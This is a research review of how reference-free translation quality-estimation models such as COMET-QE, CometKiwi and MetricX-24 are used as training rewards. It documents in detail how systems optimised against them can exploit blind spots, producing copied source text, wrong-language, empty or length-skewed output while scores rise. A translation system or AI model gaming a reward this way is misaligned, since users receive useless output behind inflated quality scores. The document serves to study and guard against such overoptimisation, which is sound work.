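# Why quality-estimation rewards favour degenerate translations: length errors, copied source text and wrong-language output

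## How a translation is scored without a reference, and how the score becomes a reward

Machine translation quality estimation (QE) predicts how good a translation is from only the source text and the translation. Older automatic scoring methods also need a reference, a human translation of the same source to compare with the machine's output. References cost money and exist for only a small share of the world's text, so QE models, which are learned from data, are useful for scoring translations that have no reference. Since about 2023, researchers have also used QE scores to train translation systems. The system produces several translations of a sentence, a QE model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This often improves translations, but in some runs the scores kept rising while the system produced output that was far too long, in the wrong language, or a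 copy of the source text.

### Human ratings and the metrics that learn from them

BLEU and chrF, the most familiar reference-based metrics, count the short runs of words or characters that a translation shares with its reference. (spBLEU is BLEU computed over subword pieces, so it can handle languages that put no spaces between words.) These counts agree rather poorly with human judgement, since a good translation can use words that the reference does not. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, gave this as a reason to use a learned metric instead. Their metric, BLEURT, is a neural network that takes a translation and its reference and predicts the rating a person would give.

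Learned metrics therefore depend on human ratings, which come in two main forms. In direct assessment (DA), a rater gives each translation a number from 0 to 100. Some raters are stricter than others, so researchers usually convert the numbers to z-scores by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error and grade its severity. *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) uses a common weighting of 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one, with the total capped at 25. A translation with one major and two minor errors loses 7 points, so it scores (25 − 7)/25, or 0.72, on the paper's 0-to-1 scale.

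MQM ratings are more careful than DA ratings, and much scarcer. For *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had DA ratings for nearly 50 language pairs but trained on MQM ratings for only four. Most public data of both kinds comes from WMT, a yearly machine translation conference where research groups enter their systems in competitions and people rate the translations.

### Inside a QE model

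The usual starting point is a pretrained multilingual encoder, a network that has already learned from raw text in many languages to turn sentences into vectors (lists of numbers). On top of it goes a regression head, a small network that turns those vectors into a single score. Training on human ratings then adjusts the model to shrink the squared error

$$\big(q - r(x,y)\big)^2,$$

where $x$ is the source, $y$ the translation, $r(x,y)$ the model's score and $q$ the human rating.

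Quality-estimation models differ in whether they encode the source and translation separately or together. COMET-QE, described in *Are References Really Needed?* (Rei, Farinha and colleagues, 2021), encodes them separately, producing a vector $s$ for the source and $h$ for the translation. The head receives both vectors, their element-wise product, and their absolute difference $|h-s|$. The DA training data contained 795,269 rated translations in 33 language pairs. COMET-QE's successor, CometKiwi (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022), joins the two texts into one sequence before encoding, so each word's representation can depend on words in the other text.

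In both designs, the sentence-level input is two pieces of text and does not include the name of the language the user asked for. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) concludes that CometKiwi inherently cannot detect whether an output is in the right language.

Later sections meet six families of learned metric, and their scales are easy to confuse.

| Family | Input besides the translation | Score |
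|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE | source | no fixed range, higher is better |
| CometKiwi | source | 0 to 1, higher is better |
| UniTE | source, reference or both | no fixed range, higher is better |
| xCOMET | source, reference or both | 0 to 1, higher is better |
| MetricX-24 | source, reference or both | 0 to 25, lower is better |
| BLEURT | reference | roughly 0 to 1 in the current version, higher is better |

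The open-ended scales come from the z-scores, which have no upper or lower limit. On the page for *wmt20-comet-qe-da*, an early COMET-QE model, Unbabel calls the score "unbounded and noisy" and recommends it for ranking translations of the same source. Unbabel's *COMET Metrics* guide gives CometKiwi's range as 0 to 1.

UniTE (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) was designed to handle all three kinds of input with one model, so a trainer can get a QE score by leaving out the reference. xCOMET and the main version of MetricX-24 work the same way. xCOMET also labels the words it classes as errors and gives each error a severity. MetricX-24 predicts MQM penalty points, so a trainer has to reverse the sign before using the score as a reward.

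### Why QE appeals to trainers

Ordinary training of a translation system needs parallel text, meaning source sentences paired with good translations. For many languages, parallel text is scarce and often poor. A QE reward needs only source sentences. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained first on parallel data, then ran the reward stage on about 85,000 sentences of monolingual text.

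The other attraction of QE models is that they agree with people nearly as well as metrics that use a reference. Rei, Farinha and colleagues measured this agreement on English–German and Chinese–English with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Their best COMET-QE model averaged 0.445, the matching model with a reference averaged 0.454, and BLEU averaged 0.140. These values are low in absolute terms, but human raters also disagree with one another, and for English–German the COMET-QE figures fell within the range of agreement between raters.

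*Alibaba-Translate China's Submission for WMT 2022 Metrics Shared Task* (2022), however, reports that source-only baselines scored more than 7 points of Kendall's tau (on a scale of 100) below their counterparts that also had a reference. Agreement also varies a great deal by language. In the development tests for CometKiwi, the final combination of models reached a Spearman correlation (another measure of rank agreement) of 0.871 for Romanian–English but only 0.380 for English–Japanese. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) reports that larger versions gained up to 10 Spearman points over the 2022 model.

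In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) tested the small 2022 model on difficult pairs of translations, where the task was to pick the one that people had rated higher. On English-to-Chinese it was right 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a general language model many times its size. On Chinese-to-English it was right 59% of the time, against 77% for GPT-4o. Gehrmann also argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do the same job under different names, and that researchers on each side rarely read the other's work.

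### From score to reward

Turning a QE model into a reward takes very little. Write $P(y \mid x;\theta)$ for the probability that a translation system with parameters $\theta$ outputs $y$ for the source $x$, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the collection of source sentences. Training looks for the parameters that give the highest average score:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim P(y \mid x;\theta)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big].$$

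Nothing in this formula mentions a human being or a correct translation. All the information about quality has to come through $r$.

In practice, the search runs as a loop. The system samples several translations of one source sentence, called candidates, with enough randomness that they differ. The QE model scores each candidate, and an update to $\theta$ makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The next round samples from the updated system. He and colleagues use a simple update that keeps only the highest-scoring of eight candidates and trains on it as if it were a correct translation. Other algorithms also use the other candidates' scores, including the one used in a later run with MetricX-24 across 101 languages.

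Because the system trains on its own output, any tendency that one round strengthens appears more often among the next round's candidates. The method is meant to reinforce good tendencies in this way.

### What can go wrong

A degenerate output is one that plainly fails as a translation. The two types that matter most here are easiest to see in an example. Suppose the task is German to English and the source is *Der Zug nach Wien fährt heute eine Stunde später ab.*

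| Output | Length ratio (in words) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The train to Vienna leaves an hour later today. | 0.9 | correct |
| The train to Vienna leaves an hour later today. Passengers should check the departure board, arrive early and keep their tickets ready. | 2.2 | length-ratio error (too long) |
| The train. | 0.2 | length-ratio error (too short) |
| Le train pour Vienne part une heure plus tard aujourd'hui. | 1.0 | off-target (French) |
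| Der Zug nach Wien fährt heute eine Stunde später ab. | 1.0 | off-target (copied source) |

The length ratio is the length of the translation divided by the length of the source. The table counts words, but real systems usually count tokens, the word pieces that a model works with. A length-ratio error is a translation whose ratio falls outside the range accepted for that language pair. The range has to vary by pair because some languages need more tokens than others to express the same content. He et al. also count repetition as a length-ratio error, because a sentence output three times is about three times as long as it should be.

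An off-target output is one that is not in the requested language. Copied source text counts as off-target, again following He and colleagues. Both off-target rows in the table have an ordinary length ratio, so a check on length alone would pass them. The French sentence is a good translation apart from its language, so a model that compares meanings across languages would probably give it a high score.

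Overoptimisation occurs when training pursues such scores so far that the reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. He and colleagues take the term from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which links it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained weaker models to imitate it, and optimised against the imitations. The gold score rose at first and then declined.

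How soon the decline sets in depends partly on how much human judgement went into the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the true improvement that training can achieve. It grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ measures how far training has moved the system from its starting point. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, moving further cannot raise the limit, and it risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The logarithm is bad news for anyone hoping to fix this with more ratings, because doubling the useful distance means squaring the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on general chat prompts, with pairwise preferences, so it would be rash to read off a number for a QE model trained on DA scores. The dependence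 on limited data seems likely to carry over.

### Why agreement on average is not enough

A QE model that agrees well with human ratings can still be badly wrong about a copied source sentence. One reason is that the ratings cover output from real translation systems, mostly competition entries, which seldom copy the source text or return an empty string. Zouhar and colleagues note that the training data usually consists of valid machine translations, which leaves the metrics weak on unusual cases. Juraska and colleagues found some types of bad translation "not sufficiently (or at all)" represented in the WMT data, and Guerreiro and colleagues make a similar point about critical errors in MQM collections.

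The correlations quoted above come from the same kind of material and show that a model can rank ordinary translations by quality. The model also scores texts unlike anything in the ratings, but neither training nor testing does much to ensure that those scores are accurate.

COMET-QE, for example, might give too high a score to a translation that copies the source. The encoder receives the same text twice, so the vectors $h$ and $s$ are identical and $|h-s|$ is zero in every coordinate. Among ordinary translations, a small difference plausibly means that the translation has kept the meaning. To give copies a low score, the head would have to learn from examples that a difference of exactly zero means failure.

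Bounding the score does not prevent training from favouring degenerate outputs. When training keeps the highest-scoring of eight candidates, only their order matters, so a degenerate output that scores 0.81 is chosen over a correct translation that scores 0.80.

Training selects for translations that the QE model scores too high, whereas a benchmark samples the model's mistakes more or less at random. Suppose a system copies the source in one output out of a thousand, and the QE model ranks copies above everything else. With eight candidates per sentence, about 8 sets in every 1,000 contain at least one copy, and each time the copy is selected. After a single round of selection, copies are about eight times as common in the training data as in the system's own output, even though the mistake would hardly change a correlation computed over thousands of ordinary translations.

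## What COMET models score when given copied, wrong-language or empty text

Selection makes copies more common only if the QE model ranks a copy above a translation. Researchers can test this without training anything, by pairing a source sentence with a bad text and scoring the pair. Several groups did this between 2022 and 2024, mostly with COMET models. The results varied a lot with the kind of bad text and the version of COMET.

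### Copied source text

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested how metrics score source text submitted as its own translation. (They are a different group from He, Wang and colleagues, who trained a system on QE rewards.) They mainly used 1,000 German–English examples from the 2021 WMT competition, each with two human translations. They scored one translation and used the other as the reference for metrics that need one. They then replaced the scored translation with the German source and ran the metrics again. A metric failed if its average score did not drop.

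| Metric | Texts | Human translation | Copied source |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE | WMT21, German–English | 0.114 | 0.126 |
| COMET-QE | TED talks, Chinese–English | 0.062 | 0.073 |
| COMET with a reference | WMT21, German–English | 0.531 | −0.079 |

COMET-QE failed on both sets of texts. The TED set has 100 paragraphs averaging seven sentences each, so the failure is not limited to German or to single sentences. The version of COMET that also uses a reference translation passed easily.

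The gap for COMET-QE is small, and an average does not show how often the copy scored higher on individual sentences. However, the copies were compared with human translations. A system in training usually produces weaker translations, so a copy would probably score higher than its other candidates more often. He, Zhang and colleagues saw copying mainly as a way to cheat in a translation contest, but in reward training a system can produce copies by chance.

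Later COMET models did better. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, assembled 36,476 test examples covering 146 language pairs and 68 types of error. Each example pairs a better and a worse translation of the same source, and the question is which one the metric scores higher. If $C$ is the number of examples that the metric gets right and $D$ the number that it gets wrong, with ties counted as wrong, the result is

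$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

A metric that is always right gets a $\tau$ of 1, one that is right half the time gets 0, and one that is always wrong gets −1. The share of correct choices is $(1+\tau)/2$.

In one part of ACES, the worse translation is a complete copy of the source. Some QE models almost always scored the copy higher. CometKiwi did not, and neither did MS-COMET-QE-22, a related model whose developers used several times as many human ratings, covering 113 languages. Only some QE models, therefore, have a preference for copies. The CometKiwi in this test was the competition entry, which averages two models with tuned weights. The version that Unbabel released for download, which most people use, is a single model and may behave differently.

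### Text in the wrong language

Zouhar and colleagues tested how COMET-22, which takes the source, the translation and a reference as input, scores output in the wrong language. They used data from the 2023 WMT competition, in which the same English sentences were translated into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese. They took one online translation system's output in all three languages and swapped the languages, so that COMET scored, for example, a Ukrainian translation against a Russian reference. For comparison, they also scored empty lines and random sentences in the correct language.

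| Text scored | English–Russian | English–Ukrainian | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation in the correct language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Russian translation | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Random fluent text, correct language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty text | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

Ukrainian output in place of Russian lowers the score by only 0.056 points, about a tenth of the gap between a correct translation and an empty line. Russian in place of Ukrainian lowers it even less. Chinese in place of Russian lowers it far more, but still scores higher than fluent Russian on an unrelated subject. The model had a reference in the correct language in every case.

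The group left CometKiwi out of this test because it takes no reference, so its input doesn't show which language was requested. This argument is sound for this kind of error and hardly needs an experiment, since CometKiwi must give a good Ukrainian translation of an English source the same score whether the user asked for Ukrainian or Russian.

The argument does not cover copies, though. An English copy of an English sentence is wrong whatever language the user asked for, leaving aside names and the like. A model can in principle learn this from the two texts alone, and the ACES result suggests that CometKiwi did. So Zouhar and colleagues go a little too far in calling the model inherently incapable of distinguishing output languages. It can notice that the output is in the source language, but it has no way to know which of the other languages was the right one. (A QE model trained for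 a single language pair could learn to reject everything else. The models that people use as rewards mostly cover many pairs.)

ACES also tests wrong-language output, using closely related languages such as Catalan in place of Spanish or Polish in place of Czech. CometKiwi got −0.359, which means it scored the translation in the correct language higher in about 32% of cases. COMET-QE got −0.505, which corresponds to about 25%.

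These numbers look worse than they are because the wrong-language text was a human translation, while the text in the correct language was a machine translation and may contain mistakes. A QE model that ignores language but judges everything else well should score the human translation higher, as Amrhein and colleagues expected. The test is good evidence that the penalty for the wrong language was too small to outweigh a difference in quality, but it is no evidence that a QE model gives extra credit for the wrong language.

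COMET-22 scored poorly even with a reference translation, at −0.318, while the simpler chrF scored 0.691. Even Spanish and Catalan differ enough in spelling for a count of shared characters to be useful.

### Empty, shortened and padded text

Under the direct assessment guidelines, an empty translation should score 0 because it preserves none of the meaning. Zouhar and colleagues found that CometKiwi gave empty lines an average of 0.315 for English–German and 0.537 for German–English, while real translations averaged about 0.8 in both directions. For German–English, empty lines scored higher than random fluent English sentences, which averaged 0.447.

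The cases in which an empty line outscores a real translation matter more here than the averages. CometKiwi scored 8 of 550 real German–English translations (1.45%) below an empty line for the same source, the highest rate among the eight translation directions. Across all eight, this happened in 25 of 12,861 cases, about 0.2%. Some of those translations may have been very poor, but even a poor translation is normally better than an empty line.

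The scores for empty lines also varied widely between source sentences. Since the output was always the same, the variation can only have come from the source. The model has apparently learned which sentences tend to have highly rated translations, and this affects its scores even when there is no translation to rate. In a training run, all the candidates for a sentence share the same source, so an empty candidate gets the highest reward when this source-based score is higher than the scores of the real translations. That seems most likely where the system translates badly, for example into a language it has seen little of in training.

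He, Zhang and colleagues tested shortened translations by cutting a growing share of tokens from the end of each one, with mixed results. On the WMT data, which is mostly single sentences, every metric's score fell as the cut grew. All the failures, including COMET-QE's, came from longer texts of several sentences. The researchers attribute the good WMT results to the close similarity between the two human translations, which makes missing words easy to spot. That cannot explain COMET-QE's result, because COMET-QE does not use the reference. It may instead have done better on WMT because cutting the end of a single sentence leaves broken grammar, while cutting a paragraph can remove whole sentences and leave the rest intact.

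ACES tests metrics on omitted and added phrases. In the addition examples, the worse translation contains a phrase that the source lacks. CometKiwi got 0.830 for omissions and 0.361 for additions. COMET-QE got 0.397 for omissions but −0.538 for additions, so it scored the translation with the unsupported phrase higher in about 77% of cases. This is a concern for anyone planning to use COMET-QE as a reward. However, the added phrases were short and fluent, so the result is weak evidence that the score keeps rising as a translation gets longer.

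Crude repetition seems to be less of a problem for COMET-QE. When He, Zhang and colleagues appended 10, 20 or 30 copies of the last four tokens to each text, COMET-QE was not among the metrics that failed. BLEURT's average score fell from 0.716 to 0.666 with ten copies, but was 0.689 with thirty.

### Errors that the same models catch

QE models can still be good at detecting ordinary translation errors. On the mistranslation part of ACES, which includes wrong numbers, wrong names and mistranslated pronouns, CometKiwi scored higher than the other 23 metrics tested, including those that use a reference translation. Its score of 0.601 corresponds to about 80% correct choices.

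In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with about 31,000 English translations from ten source languages. They took decent machine translations and introduced one controlled error into each, using 35 kinds of change. They counted how often a metric scored the original above the damaged version. COMET-QE did so 85.16% of the time. PRISM-QE, which scores a translation by the probability a multilingual translation model assigns to it, did so 97.63% of the time.

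In DEMETR, COMET-QE was more accurate on minor errors (89.85%) than on critical ones (84.49%), and in 88% of cases it scored a sentence higher without its final punctuation. When the damaged version was a translation of a different sentence, COMET-QE was right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

Karpinska and colleagues also measured how far each error lowered the score. For an original translation $t$ and a damaged version $t'$, they calculated

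$$z = \frac{r(x,t) - r(x,t')}{r(x,t) - r(x,\text{empty})},$$

so that a value of 1 means the error costs as much as deleting the whole translation. For COMET-QE, repeating the last word cost between 0.46 and 0.72, depending on the number of repeats. Replacing a name with another name cost only 0.16, as did negating the sentence. These values fit the repetition result above. They also suggest that COMET-QE responds more to whether a sentence reads well than to whether it matches the source.

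In another stress test, He, Zhang and colleagues replaced words one at a time with guesses from a language model that had no access to the source, so the text stayed readable while its meaning drifted. COMET-QE was the only metric to fail this test on the WMT data. In one example, a security service that monitors a curfew became a security force that enforced the laws, and the score rose by about 3%.

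DEMETR provides very little information about the failures that matter most in reward training. Its test of untranslated text leaves only one word of the sentence in the source language. Its "empty string" test uses a full stop, because most of the metrics do not accept an empty input. Every output is in English, so it does not test for wrong-language output.

ACES tests for wrong-language output, but the result has little effect on the overall score. Amrhein and colleagues combine ten categories into one number with a maximum of 29.1, giving mistranslation a weight of 5 and wrong language a weight of 1. They chose the low weight because language-detection software can find such errors automatically. That is reasonable when a person comparing finished systems can run the software, but a training loop has no such check unless the trainer adds one.

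### Why the models miss these errors

Three explanations recur in these papers, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The best-established explanation is that COMET models aren't told which language the user requested, and the consequence for Ukrainian and Russian follows from this by logic alone. The models do, however, have some information about which language a text is in. Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET-22 after discarding the lowest-rated quarter of the English–German examples. Its average score for a fixed set of German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790, while the average for Chinese translations stayed at 0.770. The model could hardly have learned to score only German higher without registering, in some form, which texts were German. The effect was not always limited to one language, though, since discarding the lowest-rated Chinese examples raised the German average too.

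Another explanation is that a multilingual encoder tends to give similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language. QE depends on this similarity to compare, for example, a German source with an English translation, but it also makes a good translation into the wrong language look like a good translation.

For copies, the effect is clearest in a metric by Azadi, Faili and Dousti (2022), in *Mismatching-Aware Unsupervised Translation Quality Estimation For Low-Resource Languages*. Their XLMRScore uses the vectors from a multilingual encoder directly, without any training on human ratings. Write $x_i$ for the vector of the $i$-th source token and $y_j$ for the vector of the $j$-th token in a translation of $m$ tokens, with every vector scaled to length 1. The score is

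$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_i \; x_i^{\top} y_j .$$

The metric compares each token in the translation with every source token and keeps the highest similarity. The maximum similarity is 1, for identical vectors. Every token in a copy has an identical match in the source, so each term in the sum is 1 and the copy gets the maximum score of 1. A correct translation scores lower because its tokens are not identical to their source counterparts.

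The vectors also seem to carry some information about language, since COMET penalised the German copies heavily when it had a reference. Without a reference, this information makes the problem worse, because a copy resembles the source in both language and meaning, while a correct translation resembles it only in meaning.

XLMRScore shows that a copy of the source must get the top score when a metric measures only similarity. This does not prove that COMET-QE fails for the same reason, because its regression head could have learned to give perfect matches low scores. He, Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the multilingual encoder and the absence of a language check. They are probably right, but the copy test alone does not isolate the cause.

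A model's design doesn't determine whether it handles copies well either. CometKiwi, which does, reads the source and translation together. UniTE also reads them together, but without a reference it scored −0.462 on the untranslated part of ACES, which mixes whole copies with single untranslated words. MS-COMET-QE-22 follows the COMET design and handled copies well. Amrhein and colleagues suggest that the two successful models may have learned more language-dependent representations.

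The remaining explanation is that the training data contain too few examples of these failures. Experiments support this for unrelated text. Kocyigit, Lee and Wijaya (2022), in *Better Quality Estimation for Low Resource Corpus Mining*, noticed that QE models sometimes gave nearly perfect scores to simple, correct sentences unrelated to the source. A bare date such as "December 14, 1964" scored well with many sources, most likely because translation systems never get such a date wrong and human raters had therefore never marked one down.

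To measure the problem, they tested QE models on up to 1,000 sentences in each of two languages, taking the highest-scoring candidate as each sentence's translation. MonoTransQuest, the winner of WMT's 2020 QE competition, gave the correct translation the highest score between 5% and 20% of the time. They then trained their own model twice, once on ordinary QE data and once with added examples that paired a source sentence with an unrelated sentence and a quality score of 0.

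| Language pair | MonoTransQuest | New model, ordinary data | New model, unrelated pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 7% | 3% | 97% |
| English–Chinese | 5% | 64% | 95% |
| Nepali–English | 12% | 53% | 86% |
| Sinhala–English | 20% | 46% | 74% |

The last two columns differ mainly in the added examples, so comparing them shows that missing examples caused much of the trouble with unrelated text. The same may well be true of copies and empty lines, which a model can recognise from the two texts it receives. But extra examples cannot teach a multilingual QE model to reject good Ukrainian when the user wanted Russian, unless the input also specifies the language.

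Zouhar and colleagues advise users to run language identification and to set the score of any empty or wrong-language output to 0. Anyone applying this rule in training should first check the metric's scale. A score of 0 is a severe penalty on CometKiwi, which gives real translations an average of about 0.8. COMET-QE gave human translations an average of only 0.114 in the copy test, so 0 would be only a slight penalty. On MetricX-24, 0 is the best possible score, so the rule would reward empty and wrong-language output.

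### Newer models

These measurements describe models from about 2020 to 2022 and don't establish how current ones behave. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023), in *ACES*, repeated their tests a year later on metrics that included xCOMET, larger versions of CometKiwi, and MetricX-23-QE, whose developers had added synthetic examples to the human ratings. Wrong language was still among the hardest categories. Metrics tested in both years had improved in some categories and got worse in others. The 2022 CometKiwi still ranked in the top two by combined score.

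Work from 2026 has mostly moved on to finer errors. *XQ-MEval* (2026) inserts errors into translations from English into nine languages. Some of these errors are text left in English. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses ACES examples to test how well language models mark the faulty words in a translation. Older QE models are still in use. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (November 2026), a study of meme translation, scored subtitles without references using CometKiwi, from 2022, along with xCOMET and MetricX-24.

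## How translation length changes the scores of MetricX-24 and CometKiwi

Tests on empty or truncated translations cannot isolate the effect of length, because these translations also differ from full ones in meaning. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied length while trying to hold quality constant. They tested the QE version of MetricX-24, CometKiwi, and language-model judges, which are general-purpose models prompted to mark translation errors.

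Their definition of length bias compares a model's average score at a given length with the true quality:

$$\operatorname{Bias}(\hat\theta, l) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\theta(x,y)\big] - \theta .$$

Here $\hat\theta(x,y)$ is the model's score, $\theta$ is the quality that human annotators would assign, and the average is over all source–translation pairs of length $l$. Scores are on a 100-point scale where higher is better, so a negative bias means the model scores texts of that length too low. Bias can harm training when it changes with length. If the model scored texts of every length 5 points too low, it would do no harm, because every candidate would lose the same 5 points.

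### Correct passages that grow longer

Zhang and colleagues used WMT24++, a collection of professional translations of WMT's 2024 English test set into 55 languages, with a version of each translation revised by a post-editor. They took the revised versions in ten languages and treated them as free of errors. They scored the translation of each document's first segment (one or two sentences), then added the next segment and its translation and scored the longer text, continuing up to five segments. If the added translations are correct, the score should not fall as the text gets longer. They left out documents whose five segments exceeded 500 tokens.

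It fell for all the models in all ten languages. The table gives the smallest and largest drop between one segment and five.

| Model | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| CometKiwi | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Gemini, prompted with worked examples | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini, prompted directly | 1.8 | 8.5 |

A minor MQM error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale, so adding four segments of supposedly perfect text lowers the MetricX-24 score by as much as one or two minor errors would. MetricX-24 scored five segments lower than one in 80% of the 472 documents, ranging from 69% for Arabic to 91% for Japanese. The drop was smaller when MetricX-24 also had a reference, perhaps because a reference indicates roughly how long a good translation should be.

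Zhang and colleagues also put a deliberate error in the first segment, for German and Chinese only. When the error was major, MetricX-24's score moved less as correct segments followed. A minor error barely changed the downward trend.

The result for language-model judges and the finding in *Same evaluation, more tokens* (Domhan and Zhu, 2025) that such judges mark fewer errors in longer texts can both be true of the same judge, though they seem to conflict. Domhan and Zhu compared the errors marked in a whole document with the total marked when the judge saw the same document one segment at a time. Suppose a judge wrongly marks one error in each of five segments when it sees them separately, and two errors when it sees all five together. The count rises from one to two as the passage grows, as in the Zhang experiment, but it is still well below the segment-by-segment total of five.

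### How much of the drop might be deserved

The argument depends on the revised translations being free of errors. MQM penalties add up, so if a few errors remain, a longer passage should lose more points. If the remaining errors carry an average penalty of $e$ per segment on the original 25-point scale, four extra segments add $4e$, or $16e$ on the 100-point scale. The drops of 4 to 8 points for MetricX-24 would then be fully justified if $e$ were between 0.25 and 0.5, or about one minor error in every two to four segments.

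That is not many errors by the standards of professional translation. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports MQM scores for human translations of the same English test set. Two German translations averaged 1.84 and 2.12 penalty points per segment, and a Spanish one averaged 0.55. These averages include transcribed speech, where the annotators compared the translations with a faulty automatic transcript. The speech documents have only one segment each, so the five-segment passages cannot include them. In the other kinds of text, the averages ranged from 0.80 to 2.04 for German and from 0.12 to 0.20 for Spanish.

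The revised versions should be better than this, since post-editors changed 42.8% of segments on average across the languages, according to Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, but it is hard to say how much better. For German, leftover errors could explain the whole drop unless the post-editors removed most of the errors the annotators would have marked. For Spanish, even the unrevised translation would justify a drop of only about 2 to 3 points, less than the smallest drop for MetricX-24 in any language. Different teams annotated the two languages, and the German team may have been stricter.

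Zhang and colleagues accept that longer texts may contain a few more imperfections, but consider the drops far too large for this to explain them. Their judgement looks right for Spanish but doubtful for German. CometKiwi's drop is smaller but harder to explain by extra errors. The metric was trained on DA ratings, which raters give to a text as a whole, so a longer text with the same rate of errors need not get a lower rating.

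The experiment has limited relevance to reward training because it lengthened the source and the translation together. Candidates in training share one source, so an equal penalty on all of them would leave their ranking unchanged. The effect matters more when filtering a data set by QE score, because the filter would tend to remove long sentence pairs.

### Choosing between equally good translations

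The other experiment in *Penalizing Length* is closer to training because it compares two translations of the same source. Zhang and colleagues divided the WMT24++ texts into chunks of 200 to 500 tokens and had Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, rephrase each reference translation five times. They scored these versions with the variant of MetricX that also uses the reference, and kept the best two. They discarded the pair if the two scores differed by less than 0.1, because such texts were nearly duplicates, or by more than 1.0, the penalty for one minor error. Two bilingual raters then checked the remaining pairs, and a pair stayed in only if both raters judged the quality unchanged.

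This produced 1,759 pairs, each with a shorter and a longer translation. The table shows how often each model scored the shorter one higher, counting ties as half. A model with no length bias would do so 50% of the time.

| Model | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.6% | 42.2% |

With roughly 880 pairs in each direction, the standard error of each percentage is about 1.7 points. The effects for MetricX-24 into English and CometKiwi from English are therefore so small that they are hard to distinguish from no preference. The other two QE results are well outside the range expected from chance, though 56.4% is still a modest preference.

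Gemini-2.5-Flash, by contrast, clearly favoured longer translations. An earlier version of the paper's abstract attributed a preference for shorter text to both QE models and language-model judges, but the revised results no longer support that. Two smaller judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, were close to 50%, but their figures are based on 731 and 940 pairs because the researchers' software often couldn't read their answers. xCOMET-XL was at 53.2% across both directions.

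The results for single languages need even more caution. The paper highlights any result more than 5 points from 50%. With about 88 pairs per language and direction, an unbiased model would differ from 50% by that much by chance about a third of the time.

A real length preference should grow as the two translations become more different in length. Adding up the paper's counts across languages gives the following shares for the shorter translation:

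| Model and direction | Up to 20 tokens apart | 20–40 tokens | 40–60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE, from English | 53% | 59% | 62% |
| MetricX-24 QE, into English | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| CometKiwi, from English | 50% | 47% | 58% |
| CometKiwi, into English | 53% | 69% | 71% |

Only CometKiwi into English shows a clear rise in preference for the shorter translation as the length difference grows. Korean and Japanese contribute a good deal to this rise. At a difference of 20 to 40 tokens, CometKiwi scored the shorter translation higher in 23 of 25 Korean pairs and 12 of 14 Japanese ones. MetricX-24 from English shows a gentler rise, and the other two rows show no steady pattern. The left-hand column, where the preference is weakest, contains 1,051 of the 1,759 pairs.

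CometKiwi's preference for shorter text may come partly from its input limit. Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* that the model reads at most 512 tokens, counting source and translation together. When they used QE scores to pick the best of several document translations, the benefit held up to about 256 source tokens and then shrank quickly. If the 500-token limit on the chunks applied to source and translation separately, CometKiwi would have missed the end of many pairs, and more of it when the translation was longer. The limit would not explain why the preference appears only in translation into English.

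Another possible cause is that languages need different numbers of tokens for the same content. Zhang and colleagues tested this by correlating each language's usual expansion with the preference for shorter translations. Of 24 correlations, one was significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce.

The pairs may also differ slightly in quality. The filter allows a difference of up to one minor error, and a small model that rephrases a text at greater length may introduce slightly more errors than one that shortens it. A large difference is unlikely when two raters both see no change, but a small one could be enough to produce a result of 52% or 54%. These percentages also don't show how big the score differences were. The later training run with MetricX-24 can help show whether a skew of this size makes a trained system's output shorter.

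### Too few long, perfect examples

Zhang and colleagues trace MetricX-24's bias to its training data. They grouped WMT translations into texts of up to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens and found that fewer of the longer texts had perfect human MQM scores. MetricX-24 also gave fewer perfect scores to longer texts.

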